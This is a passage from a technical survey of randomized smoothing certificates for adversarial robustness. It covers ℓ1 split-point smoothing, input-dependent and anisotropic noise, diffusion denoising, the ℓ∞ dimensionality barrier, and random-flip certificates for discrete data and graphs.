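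Against ℓ2 attacks, Yang and colleagues tried uniform noise in a ball and several families with lighter or heavier tails, all spherically symmetric. These performed about as well as Gaussian noise, but none surpassed it. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) treated the choice of noise as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, designed new non-Gaussian families for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and reported better certificates than earlier work. The later ℓ2 methods described below still use Gaussian noise, more because of the available models than because of geometry.

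### Certifying ℓ1 attacks without sampling

Levine and Feizi found a way to get the uniform-noise guarantee without any randomness at the time of use. Their method starts from a different way of hiding a pixel's exact value. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. For each one, the program picks a split point s uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ is at least 0.5:

- If s is below 1, it cuts the range from 0 to 1 into two pieces, and the program replaces the pixel value with the midpoint of the piece that contains it.
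- If s is 1 or more, there is no cut, and the program replaces the value with 0.5, which carries no information.

An attacker who changes a pixel value by δ changes its replacement only if the split point falls between the old and new values, which has probability |δ|/(2λ). The chance that at least one replacement in the image changes is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is the attack's ℓ1 size divided by 2λ. No class's share of the vote can change by more than this. The radius is therefore λ(p_A − p_B), which equals the uniform-noise radius when the runner-up holds all the remaining votes.

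This sum of probabilities is a valid upper limit even when the events depend on each other, so the split points don't have to be independent. Levine and Feizi therefore fix a list of offsets, one for each pixel value, when they train the classifier. When the classifier is used, a single number shifts all the split points together, wrapping around at 2λ. Ordinary image files store each value in steps of 1/255, so this number has only 2λ × 255 distinct settings. Running the base classifier once for each setting gives an exact vote count. At the strongest noise they tested (σ = 3.5, or λ of about 6.06), this takes about 3,090 runs instead of 100,000.

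Ordinary additive noise doesn't allow this shortcut. Levine and Feizi give a counterexample with two pixels that receive identical uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5. The base classifier returns class A when the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4. On the image (0.8, 0.2), class A gets every vote, because identical noise leaves the difference of 0.6 unchanged. On (0.6, 0.4), class A gets none. An attack of ℓ1 size 0.4 therefore shifts the vote by 100 percentage points, while independent noise would allow at most 40. The noisy copies of the two images lie on separate parallel lines, as with random brightness shifts and a single-pixel attack. Split points avoid the problem because they move nearby values to the same midpoint.

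Exact counting gives a certificate that holds with certainty, whereas sampling leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure. It also needs no safety margin for sampling error, and it uses the runner-up's exact vote instead of pessimistically assuming that one rival holds all the remaining votes, so a class with less than half the vote can still be certified. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 3.5, certification took 0.41 seconds per image, compared with 13.44 for sampled uniform noise. Certified accuracy at radius 4.0 rose from 27% to 36%, with stability training in both cases.

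Exact counting explains only part of this gain. Levine and Feizi also tested independent, randomly sampled split points. At moderate noise levels these did no better than additive noise, so exact counting accounts for most of the improvement there. At high noise levels the split points themselves helped more. At σ = 3.5, about 92% of pixel values carry no information. Split points turn all of these into exactly 0.5, which a network can easily learn to ignore, whereas additive noise scatters them over a wide range. At the lowest noise level the methods performed similarly.

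The guarantee covers only attacked images whose values also lie on the 1/255 grid. This limit is reasonable for a service that accepts ordinary image files, but not for one that accepts arbitrary decimal values. Levine and Feizi left open whether a similar method exists for other norms.

### Different noise for different pixels

So far every pixel value has received equally strong noise. A defender may prefer to add less noise near the centre of a photograph, where the subject usually is, and more at the edges. The proof needs only a change of units. If pixel value i gets Gaussian noise with standard deviation σᵢ, dividing each value by its own σᵢ turns the noise into standard Gaussian noise. The prediction is therefore stable for every attack δ with

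√( Σ (δᵢ/σᵢ)² ) < Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The certified region is an ellipsoid that is longer in directions with stronger noise. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) proved this in *ANCER*, along with an ℓ1 version that uses uniform noise of different widths. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) generalized the result in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* so that any certificate for equal noise converts to one for unequal noise.

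An ellipsoid is harder to score than a ball because its extent depends on direction. Suppose a two-pixel grayscale image is smoothed with noise levels of 0.25 and 1.0, and the top class gets 99% of the votes. The certified region extends 0.58 in one direction and 2.33 in the other. The largest ball inside it has a radius of 0.58, so the weakest noise sets the ordinary ℓ2 radius. Eiras and colleagues also report a "proxy radius", based on the region's volume, which uses the geometric mean of the noise levels and is 1.16 here, twice the ordinary radius. Hong and colleagues use the same measure under another name and note that it isn't a formal guarantee. In this example, an attack of length 1 along the short direction is smaller than the proxy radius but lies outside the certified region.

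ANCER chooses a separate set of noise levels for each test image. It maximizes the certified region's volume while keeping the enclosed ball at least as large as the best one equal noise can give. On ImageNet, with networks trained using Cohen and colleagues' method, certified accuracy at an ordinary ℓ2 radius of 1.0 was 41% with one fixed σ, 46% with the best single σ for each image, and 62% with ANCER. These gains depend on how the system handles noise levels that vary from image to image.

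### When the noise depends on the input

A deployed system has only the image it receives, which may have been attacked. If it chooses the noise based on that image, the attack can change the noise too. The standard proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the noise has the same distribution for the clean and attacked images.

Even a small difference in noise level can ruin the certificate in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a noise pattern with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, rarely more than 1 above or below. With σ = 0.45, the typical length is 24.9. Even if the attack hasn't changed the image, the noisy copies form two thin shells that barely overlap, and a base classifier could classify the two shells differently.

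In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) calculated how much σ can differ between a clean image and an attacked one. When the top class gets 99.9% of the vote, no certificate is possible if σ at the attacked image is below 95.3% of its value at the clean image on CIFAR-10, or below 99.4% on ImageNet. In practice the two values must be even closer, because these limits don't account for the size of the attack. They also showed that earlier methods with input-dependent noise lacked valid guarantees. Their own method varies σ very slowly from one image to another. This reduced some of the problems of fixed noise, but they considered further improvement necessary.

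The alternative is to let σ jump, but only outside the certified region. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) states that if σ is constant within a distance R_σ of the image, and the ordinary certificate with that σ has radius R_c, the prediction is stable up to the smaller of R_σ and R_c. This holds because, within that distance, the system behaves exactly like an ordinary smoothed classifier with a fixed σ.

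ANCER meets the condition by storing each region it certifies and reusing the stored noise and answer for any later image that falls inside. Results can depend on the order in which images arrive. If an attacked image arrives before its clean original, the original's certificate doesn't cover it, because ANCER hasn't stored that certificate yet. Each prediction also takes longer as the number of stored regions grows. Eiras and colleagues recommend the method for offline use.

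Sun and colleagues avoid the memory by smoothing the choice of σ too. One smoothed classifier picks σ from a short list and certifies that choice, and another uses the chosen σ to classify the image. Each step gets half of the permitted failure probability. To train the first classifier, they label every training image with the σ that gives it the largest radius, estimated from only 100 noisy copies. The procedure adds about 60% to the computation at inference time. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is higher than that of earlier input-dependent methods, by a relative 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75. However, an image near the border between two choices of σ gets a small radius, no matter how stable its label is.

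Hong and colleagues describe three versions of their method. One tailors the noise to each image, computing it from the clean image and holding it fixed for every attacked copy. Their proof is valid for that arrangement, but a deployed system doesn't have the clean image and would have to recompute the noise from the attacked one. The certificate doesn't apply to that system without a guarantee that the noise stays the same. The other two versions don't have this problem because they use one noise pattern for all images, either designed by hand or learned from the training set.

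### Why Gaussian noise persists

Despite the uniform-noise results, Gaussian noise has a large practical advantage in defending against ℓ1 attacks, because powerful models for removing it already exist.

Instead of training a network on noisy images, a defender can clean up each noisy copy before an ordinary network classifies it. The certificate remains valid, with the denoiser and the network together serving as the base classifier. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, make good denoisers. Their training consists of mixing an image x with standard Gaussian noise ε in known proportions,

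√a · x + √(1 − a) · ε,

and learning to estimate ε. Dividing the mixture by √a gives x plus Gaussian noise with σ = √((1 − a)/a), which is exactly what smoothing uses. For σ = 0.5, the matching value of a is 0.8. The program multiplies the noisy image by √0.8 and hands it to the diffusion model, which treats it like one of its own training examples.

The standard method for denoising with a diffusion model, introduced by Carlini and colleagues in 2022, removes all the noise in one step. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that running the usual many steps would be slow, especially for 100,000 noisy copies of an image, and would let errors build up. Uniform or Laplace noise doesn't match the noise that diffusion models learned to remove. Fu and Wang (2024) note in *Certified PEFTSmoothing* that custom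 denoisers have to be trained separately for each type and strength of noise. They instead adapted large pretrained classifiers to Gaussian noise by adjusting a small number of parameters. On ImageNet, this performed about as well as a diffusion denoiser, with roughly a thousandth as many parameters to train.

One-step denoising produces the image x + σ(ε − ε̂), where ε̂ is the model's estimate of the noise ε, so any error in the estimate remains in the image, multiplied by σ. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that denoised copies of 3,000 CIFAR-10 images moved further from the originals as σ grew. To make the classifier more accurate despite these errors, they started from random noise, adjusted it step by step to maximize the classifier's error after denoising, and trained the classifier on the results. They report the best ℓ2 certificates to date on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and the handwritten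 digits of MNIST. Sun and colleagues also use a diffusion denoiser, in both stages of their system.

Better denoising also weakens the case for using uniform noise against ℓ1 attacks if it more often produces votes above about 93%. For such votes, a Gaussian certificate has a larger radius than uniform noise with the same variance, and it automatically covers ℓ1 attacks of the same size. A fair test would still have to tune the strength of both types of noise.

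## Why certificates for ℓ∞ attacks shrink with image size

An ℓ∞ limit caps how much an attacker can change each pixel value, but the attacker may change every value by that much. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) call this the most standard threat model for adversarial examples and say that limits of 8 or 16 steps out of 255 receive most attention.

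If an attacker moves each of d pixel values by ε, the attack has a Euclidean length of ε√d, and no attack within the ℓ∞ limit is longer. An ℓ2 certificate with radius r therefore covers every ℓ∞ attack up to r/√d. The square root of d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet, which gives these figures:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values (d) | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| ℓ∞ radius covered by an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.33/255 |
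| ℓ2 radius needed to cover 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| Gaussian σ needed for that radius at a 99% vote | 0.75 | 5.2 |

Ordinary image files store pixel values in whole steps of 1/255, so an ℓ∞ radius of 0.33/255 allows no change to a file. The underlying ℓ2 certificate is still useful because it covers one-step changes to about 16,000 of the 150,528 values.

Stronger noise isn't a practical solution. A σ of 5.2 is more than five times the range from black to white, and even 100,000 unanimous votes would only lower the required σ to 3.2. In the 2019 experiments of Cohen and colleagues, ImageNet accuracy had already dropped to 44% at σ = 1. Certified accuracy was 12% at an ℓ2 radius of 3.0, which corresponds to an ℓ∞ limit of about 2/255.

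For Gaussian noise, r/√d is the largest ℓ∞ radius that can be certified from p_A alone. The worst base classifier for an ℓ2 attack has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack, and that attack can be in the direction that changes every pixel value at once. Certifying a larger radius requires different noise or more information than p_A.

### Different noise shapes

Changing the shape of the noise helped a lot against ℓ1 attacks. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, showed why the same approach fails for ℓ∞. For example, a base classifier might add up all d pixel values and compare the total with a threshold. An attack that raises every value by ε raises the total by dε. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel with standard deviation σ, the noise in the total has standard deviation of only σ√d, because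 positive and negative values partly cancel. The ratio of the attack's effect to the noise therefore grows in proportion to √d. The shape of the noise hardly matters, because the sum of many independent values is close to Gaussian.

For any symmetric, continuous noise drawn independently for each pixel value, this argument limits the ℓ∞ radius to

R ≤ σ/(2√2 · √d) · ( 1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B ).

With a 99-to-1 vote, the bound is 7.07σ/√d. Gaussian noise certifies a radius of 2.33σ/√d, so no other noise of this kind with the same σ can certify a radius more than about three times as large. The bound becomes loose as the vote approaches unanimity. For a narrower family that includes Laplace, Gaussian and uniform noise, Kumar and colleagues proved a second bound that stays within a constant factor of the Gaussian radius even then.

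Uniform noise, the best choice against ℓ1 attacks, is especially poor against ℓ∞ attacks. If each value gets noise between −b and b, the ℓ∞ radius is below 2b/d for any vote. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, that is about 0.003/255. The noise covers a box, and shifting that box slightly along all 150,528 axes leaves almost no overlap with the original.

A different noise shape could still help if networks classified images more reliably under it. On CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues found that at a fixed σ, shape had almost no effect on the vote for the correct class for images of median certified robustness. Among the several shapes Yang and colleagues tested against ℓ∞ attacks on the same dataset, spheres did better than cubes or the higher-dimensional version of a square on its corner. The ideal shape for ℓ∞, the Wulff crystal, is a polytope that is hard to sample from, but a sphere closely approximates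 it in high dimensions.

### Limits that hold for any noise

Requiring independent noise restricts the defender, who could otherwise correlate the noise between pixels. Blum and colleagues dropped this requirement. They asked what noise distribution would keep the smoothed classifier's prediction unchanged under every allowed attack, for any base classifier, whenever the leading class is ahead by more than δ. For such a distribution, the total variation distance between the noise and its shifted copy must be at most δ for every allowed shift, because a larger distance would allow the prediction to change for some base classifier.

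Noise that hides a long shift has to be wide in that direction. An ℓ∞ limit of ε allows shifts of length ε√d, and Blum and colleagues showed that at least d/2 mutually perpendicular directions allow shifts of that order. The noise has to be wide in all of them, so by Pythagoras its squared lengths add up to

average of ‖noise‖₂² ≥ (ε²d²/800) · (1 − δ)/δ².

Averaged over the d pixel values, the noise variance must grow in proportion to d. At least 99% of the values need noise of this order, so the defender can't confine it to a few unimportant pixels. The result shows how the required noise grows with image size, but its constant is too small to settle any particular case. For ImageNet images with an attack limit of 8/255 and a 50-point lead, it requires a typical standard deviation of at least 0.6 per value, whereas Gaussian noise needs about 18.

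Hayes found a similar limit for noise families made by shifting and stretching one basic shape. According to Ettedgui and colleagues, his bound is loose because he used the KL divergence, and the bound of Kumar and colleagues is tighter. Yang and colleagues proved the most general result, which allows the noise distribution to vary in any way from one image to another and includes accuracy directly instead of inferring the harm from the size of the noise.

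Their theorem requires two things of a smoothing scheme, which assigns a distribution q_x of noisy copies to every image x:

1. **Robustness.** If any base classifier gives a class at least 1/2 + s of the vote at x, that class still has at least half the vote at every image within distance ε.
2. **Accuracy.** For any two images at least distance 1 apart, some base classifier gets votes on them that differ by at least a.

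The second condition rules out a useless defence that buries every image in so much noise that all images look alike. If s is small enough compared with a, then for attacks measured in any ℓp norm with p ≥ 1 the theorem gives

ε ≤ constant · (s/a)^(1/4) · min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)).

For ℓ1 and ℓ2 the last factor is 1, so the limit doesn't depend on the image size. For ℓ∞ the factor is 1/√d. Gaussian noise reaches this rate for every p, so other noise can improve on it by at most a constant factor.

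The proof treats smoothing as a map from images to probability distributions. To be both robust and accurate, a smoothing scheme must map nearby images to similar distributions and distant images to clearly different ones. It must therefore roughly preserve distances, where the distance between distributions is total variation.

ℓ∞ distances can't be preserved this way. Take d changes, each altering a different pixel value by 1, and combine them with random signs. The result has an ℓ∞ size of 1, the same as each change alone. Under total variation, a combination of this kind has to grow at least in proportion to √d, much as perpendicular steps do in ordinary geometry. Mathematicians measure this difference with a quantity called cotype, and it forces any map from ℓ∞ space into distributions to distort distances by a factor of order √d. The certified radius shrinks by that factor.

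### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem's constants are unspecified, so it gives a rate of decline but no maximum radius for ImageNet. It also requires robustness for every base classifier, including one that adds up pixel values. A trained network may be far less vulnerable to a small change spread over all pixels, but a certificate that uses only p_A can't take that into account. The theorem covers two-class problems, and Yang and colleagues left open whether the barrier is equally strong with more classes. The barrier does apply to current methods, which bound the top two classes separately.

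The accuracy condition, which they call very mild, is more demanding than it looks for ℓ∞, because two images that differ only in one pixel, black in one and white in the other, are already at distance 1. A photograph classifier doesn't need to tell those two apart. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out noise that hides single pixels but leaves whole objects recognizable, with σ growing as √d. The accuracy lost by σ = 1 on ImageNet suggests that networks are far from tolerating that much noise.

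Most attempts to get past the barrier collect information beyond p_A, and many report gains for ℓ2 attacks. Through the conversion, a larger ℓ2 radius always gives an ℓ∞ radius larger by the same percentage. But the ℓ2 radius would have to grow in proportion to √d to keep the ℓ∞ radius from shrinking as images get larger.

### Measuring the slope of the vote

The √d in the conversion comes from a worst-case classifier that depends equally on every pixel value. The gradient of the smoothed classifier, which is how fast the vote changes with each pixel value, can show that the actual classifier isn't like that. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) considers only the base classifiers that match both the measured vote and the measured gradient, and finds the worst of them. As in the earlier number-line example, a gentle slope rules out a flat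 boundary and enlarges the certified region.

A Gaussian-smoothed classifier is so smooth that its derivatives of all orders at one point determine it everywhere. In principle, these derivatives are enough to compute the exact region in which the winning class keeps more than half the vote, so the impossibility results don't apply to certificates based on these derivatives.

The gradient can be estimated from votes alone, by averaging the noise patterns on which the winning class was returned, but this average is so noisy that estimating the full gradient would take about 10 billion samples per image on CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion on ImageNet. Mohapatra and colleagues found ways to estimate the summary figures used in ℓ1 and ℓ2 certificates with fewer samples. The ℓ∞ certificate uses the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and the number of samples needed to estimate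 that sum still grows in proportion to d.

With 4,000,000 samples per image, 40 times the usual number, they improved certified accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, though they describe the improvement as small. At practical sample sizes, they instead divide the ℓ2 radius by √d. Their large gains were against ℓ1 attacks and attacks on a single colour channel.

### Votes under a second distribution

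Another way to learn about the base classifier is to test it under a second noise distribution. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the original noise without its long patterns. If the base classifier is always right on the shorter ones, then even in the worst case the winning class's region must contain a whole ball around the clean image. This rules out the flat boundary, which would cut through the ball.

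Their theorem assumes that the base classifier makes no errors on noise below some length, for example the shorter half of all Gaussian noise patterns. It also uses a modified Gaussian smoothing distribution whose noise patterns vary widely in length, whereas nearly all ordinary Gaussian patterns have a length close to σ√d. For large enough d, the ℓ2 radius is then at least 0.02σ√d. Dividing by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of at least 0.02σ, or about 2.5/255 at σ = 0.5, which would no longer shrink as images get larger.

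In practice, even when all the sampled predictions agree, the certificate must allow for a small error rate, which can weaken the worst-case guarantee in high dimensions. Li and colleagues found in simulations that this allowance quickly suppresses the √d growth. Double sampling still gave larger ℓ2 radii than the standard certificate on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 100,000 samples, and using 200,000 to 800,000 samples widened the advantage. They ran no ℓ∞ experiments because, for this noise, the ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d. The measured benefit is therefore a somewhat larger constant, and the barrier has been overcome only in theory.

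Ettedgui and colleagues extend the idea to many noise distributions. With enough of them, a certificate can come arbitrarily close to the smoothed classifier's true robustness, but their general proof needs a number of distributions that grows exponentially with d. They also tested whether a better certificate was possible on real networks. If the standard certificate were optimal at an image, widening the noise slightly would lower the vote. On CIFAR-10, with uniform noise in a ball, the vote rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, so the standard certificate understates robustness at those images. This analysis concerns ℓ2 attacks, however.

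### Restricting the space

If the barrier comes from the number of dimensions, one possible remedy is to use fewer. Projected smoothing does this by keeping only the part of an image that lies in a chosen subspace and adding noise there. Whether this helps against ℓ∞ attacks depends on the subspace. Keeping k individual pixel values limits the attack's ℓ2 length to ε√k. But a subspace that keeps the smooth, large-scale content of the image may not help, because raising every pixel value by ε is a smooth change and keeps its full length of ε√d.

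Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, split an image into two smaller ones with m and n values, where m + n = d, and smooth each separately. They argue that the upper bound on even the ℓ2 radius falls as 1/√d under ordinary smoothing, and their method improves this rate to 1/√m + 1/√n. With two equal halves this is 2.83/√d, which has a larger constant but still shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The claimed gain is for ℓ2, and converting to an ℓ∞ radius still divides it by another √d.

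A defender might instead discard noisy copies that are unrealistic or that the network is unsure about, and count votes among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that this can invalidate the certificate. An attack can change which copies are kept as well as how the network labels them. Suppose a filter discards nine of every ten copies and one class wins 90% of the remainder. Only 9% of all noisy copies were both kept and given that label, and the standard proof applies to this 9% rather than the 90%.

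Their smallest example is on the number line with σ = 1. The filter keeps copies below −1, which get label 0, and copies above 1, which get label 1. At the point −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6% of the votes from the kept copies, and putting this figure into the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the answer changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. Counting the discarded copies in the total gives a radius of exactly 0.1.

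The usual formula remains valid if the retained set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set of images with every value between 0 and 1 is convex, but with 150,528 values and σ = 0.5, practically no noisy copy would fall inside it. For some other filters, Khilji and colleagues give a valid certificate based on the Rényi divergence. In a test on CIFAR-10.2, a newer set of images similar to those in CIFAR-10, this certificate covered more images than the method of counting the discarded copies did. These radii are all for ℓ2 attacks, so the work corrects filtered certificates but does not ease the ℓ∞ problem.

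### Looking twice

Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, take advantage of a weakness specific to ℓ∞ attackers, who can't save up their budget and spend it all on the most important pixels. Their method looks at the image twice:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the image. A network uses this noisy copy to produce a mask, which gives each pixel value a weight between 0 and 1.
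2. Multiply the original image by the mask and add fresh noise. Its standard deviation is σ₂ times the root-mean-square weight in the mask.
3. Classify a weighted average of the two noisy images.

Masking reduces how far an ℓ∞ attack can move the image, so the second look needs less noise for the same protection. For example, two looks with σ₁ = σ₂ = 0.71 together give the same protection as a single look with σ = 0.5. If the mask keeps a quarter of the pixel values and blanks the rest, the second look needs noise of only 0.35. Averaging the two looks then leaves noise of about 0.32 on the pixels the mask keeps, compared with 0.5 under ordinary smoothing.

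The mask depends on the input, which invalidated several earlier adaptive methods. Here the proof accounts for it. The mask is computed only from the first noisy copy, and the analysis charges that copy to the total noise budget. A composition theorem from differential privacy then gives the ℓ∞ radius

R = ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ) / ( 2 · √( d · (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) ) ).

This formula has no penalty for adapting the second look to the first. The gain comes from a higher p_A, because the base classifier receives a cleaner image. An ℓ2 attacker could put the whole attack into the unmasked pixels, and Lyu and colleagues say the noise reduction therefore doesn't apply to ℓ2.

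On ImageNet, the method raised certified accuracy by up to 1.6 percentage points over ordinary smoothing. On a test built from CIFAR-10 images and on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, it raised accuracy on unattacked images by 1 to 15 points, with the largest gain on the CIFAR-10 test. These gains hold under the ℓ∞ threat model, but the formula still contains the factor √d. The radius therefore keeps shrinking as resolution increases if higher-resolution images need the same fraction of their pixels.

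*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies the same accounting to a diffusion model, which starts from pure noise and reconstructs the image from a series of noisy observations of it. The resulting guarantee covers ℓ2 attacks.

### Deterministic verification

Deterministic verifiers avoid the conversion. An ℓ∞ limit keeps each pixel value within ε of its original value. A typical verifier carries these ranges through the network layer by layer and certifies the image if the winning class's lowest possible score is higher than every other class's highest possible score. It uses the network's actual weights, so it doesn't have to allow for a hypothetical classifier that adds up pixels. However, the ranges tend to become too wide as they pass through more layers, and the verifier may then fail to certify a safe image.

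In 2020, Yang and colleagues wrote that no verifier scaled to practical networks. In 2024, Lyu and colleagues still described smoothing as the notable exception among provable defences, which in general didn't focus on the largest and most accurate classifiers. These remarks don't cover verifiers from 2025 or 2026, and better software and training methods could let verifiers handle larger networks. The 1/√d limit is a theorem, so it won't improve for smoothing certificates that use only the vote. For pixel changes of up to 8/255, a verifier is therefore the better first choice if the network is small enough. Smoothing can handle networks for ImageNet-sized images, but at usable noise levels its ℓ∞ certificates cover changes of only a step or two in each pixel's value.

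## Random flips for discrete data: pixel values, graph edges and words

Some attackers replace values outright instead of changing them slightly. They add a link to a social network, swap a word in a review, or set a few pixels to any value. The ℓ0 size of such an attack is the number of entries it changes, regardless of how much each one changes.

Replacing random entries with random other symbols suits this threat model better than adding Gaussian noise, which is a poor fit. An edge in a graph is either present or absent, and a word can't be moved part of the way from "good" to "poor". Even when the entries are numbers, Gaussian noise protects against changes that are small in distance, while an ℓ0 attacker can turn a pixel from black to white and use only one change.

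### One entry that may flip

Take an input made of zeros and ones, such as a list of which words occur in a document. The program flips each entry independently with probability q, and the attacker changes one entry from 0 to 1. Every other entry has the same distribution before and after the attack, so the proof can ignore them. At q = 0.3, only two outcomes matter:

| Noisy value of the attacked entry | From the clean input (P) | From the attacked input (Q) | Likelihood ratio (Q ÷ P) |
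|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 0.43 |
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 2.33 |

The worst base classifier returns the winning class whenever the entry reads 0. That uses up 70 points of the clean vote and leaves 30 points after the attack. To keep a majority, the winner needs another 20 points from the second row, where each point of clean vote is worth 2.33 points after the attack. Those 20 points therefore take 8.6 points of clean vote, and the certificate holds if p_A exceeds about 0.786. For any q below one half, the condition is

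p_A > (1 − q) + q(½ − q)/(1 − q).

At q = 0.1, the winning class needs more than about 0.944 of the vote. Weaker noise keeps the input easier to read but also makes the attacked entry easier to recognize, so the base classifier's predictions must be closer to unanimous across noisy copies.

### Several entries at once

If the attacker changes r entries, the likelihood ratio depends only on how many of those r the noise happens to flip. The noisy inputs therefore fall into r + 1 groups, and the program fills them in order of their ratios, as in the four-row example earlier. The same calculation for up to four changes gives these minimum votes:

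| Entries changed | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.944 | 0.786 |
| 2 | 0.994 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.9993 | 0.906 |
| 4 | 0.99992 | 0.944 |

At q = 0.1, the sampling ceiling of 0.99993 for 100,000 votes stops the certificate at four changes.

Lee and colleagues derived this certificate for entries with any number of possible values. The program keeps each entry with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with one of the other values, all equally likely. They also showed why the certificate beats a Gaussian one on binary data. Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.95 and rounding to 0 or 1 is the same as flipping with q = 0.3. But the Gaussian proof also covers base classifiers that read the noisy values before rounding, so it requires a higher vote. For one, two and three changes, it requires votes of 85%, 93% and 97%, while the flip certificate requires 79%, 90% and 91%.

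On black-and-white images of handwritten digits, the flip certificate covered 3.46 changed pixels on average. The Gaussian certificate covered 1.80 for the same network, and 2.38 for a network trained with Gaussian noise. On ImageNet in 2019, certified accuracy against one changed colour value was 54% with random replacement and 37% with Gaussian noise. Against seven changed values, the figures were 18% and 14%. A pixel has three colour values, so recolouring a single pixel can count as three changes.

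The digit images are small enough that Lee and colleagues could try every possible attack on one or two pixels and check how much the certificate understates robustness. The network withstood all single-pixel attacks on 95.4% of images, and the certificate covered 92.1%. With two pixels, the figures were 92.6% and 77.4%. The certificate covers fewer images because it uses only the vote.

Lee and colleagues' ImageNet certificate took about four days to compute for each noise level and attack size, though the result could then be reused for every image. They grouped noisy images by how many entries differed from the clean image and how many differed from the attacked one, and the number of groups can approach the square of the image size. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, ignored the entries that the attacker doesn't change.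 Each remaining entry has its clean value, its attacked value or some other value, and only the number of clean values minus the number of attacked values matters. An attack on r entries therefore needs only 2r + 1 groups, and computing the same certificate takes 2.5 milliseconds.

### Graphs, where most entries are zero

The speed matters most for graphs, because a graph with n nodes has n² possible edges. A graph neural network classifies a node, such as a user account or a scientific paper, from its own features and those of its neighbours. An attacker who runs a fake account may be able to change its label by linking it to reputable accounts.

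Equal flip rates fail here because real graphs are sparse. Bojchevski and colleagues give the example of Cora-ML, a citation network with 2,810 nodes and an average of six edges per node. Flipping 1% of the entries in its adjacency matrix adds about 28 random edges to each node. The false edges then far outnumber the real ones, yet a 1% flip rate is still too low to certify much.

The solution is to flip ones and zeros at different rates. The program deletes each existing edge with a high probability p₋ and adds each missing edge with a tiny probability p₊. This makes the noise depend on the input. Such dependence invalidated several methods for images, but this proof accounts for the difference in noise between the clean and attacked graphs.

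The certificate now gives the number of edges the attacker may add (r_a) and the number they may delete (r_d). If the noise adds each missing edge with probability p₊ = 0.01 and deletes each existing edge with probability p₋ = 0.6, the greedy rule requires a vote above 70% to certify against one deleted edge and above 82% for one added edge. The threshold is higher for an addition because an edge the attacker adds survives the noise 40% of the time, while noise alone would put an edge in the same place only 1% of the time. Seeing that edge is therefore strong evidence that the noisy graph came from the attacker's version. For attacks that mix additions and deletions, the noisy graphs fall into r_a + r_d + 1 groups, whatever the size of the graph.

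Bojchevski and colleagues compared noise settings on the node features of Cora-ML, which are also sparse lists of zeros and ones. The figures are the largest certified number of changes of each kind, averaged over nodes:

| Noise | Deletions | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rates, 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| p₊ = 0, p₋ = 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

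Adding an edge or a feature is usually easier than removing one, but the deletion certificate in the last row can still cover additions the attacker has already made. If the attacker has added up to 18 entries, deleting them restores the clean graph, so a certificate against 18 deletions guarantees the same label for both graphs. It does not guarantee that the label stays the same when entries are added to a graph known to be clean.

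Changes to edges were harder to certify against than changes to features, and added edges were the hardest. Most nodes have few neighbours, so a few new ones can outweigh them. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the graph models they tested was really robust, especially to edge changes.

### Repairing the graph before the vote

The program has to add many random edges itself to withstand an attacker who adds many edges. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditVotes* that this noise pushes accuracy on unattacked graphs below 50% at an addition rate of only 0.1. They keep the heavy noise and add two steps to the vote.

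First, a rewiring model repairs each randomized graph. It predicts from the node features which pairs of nodes belong together, then removes unlikely edges and adds likely ones. One version measures how many features two nodes share, and two others learn the relation from data. Like an image denoiser, the rewiring model counts as part of the base classifier, so the proof doesn't change.

Next, a filter discards the network's low-confidence votes. Khilji and colleagues showed that the usual formula can fail after this step. Lai and colleagues instead prove a new certificate, which holds for any filter that depends only on the randomized graph, so the same randomized graph passes or fails whether it came from the clean graph or the attacked one.

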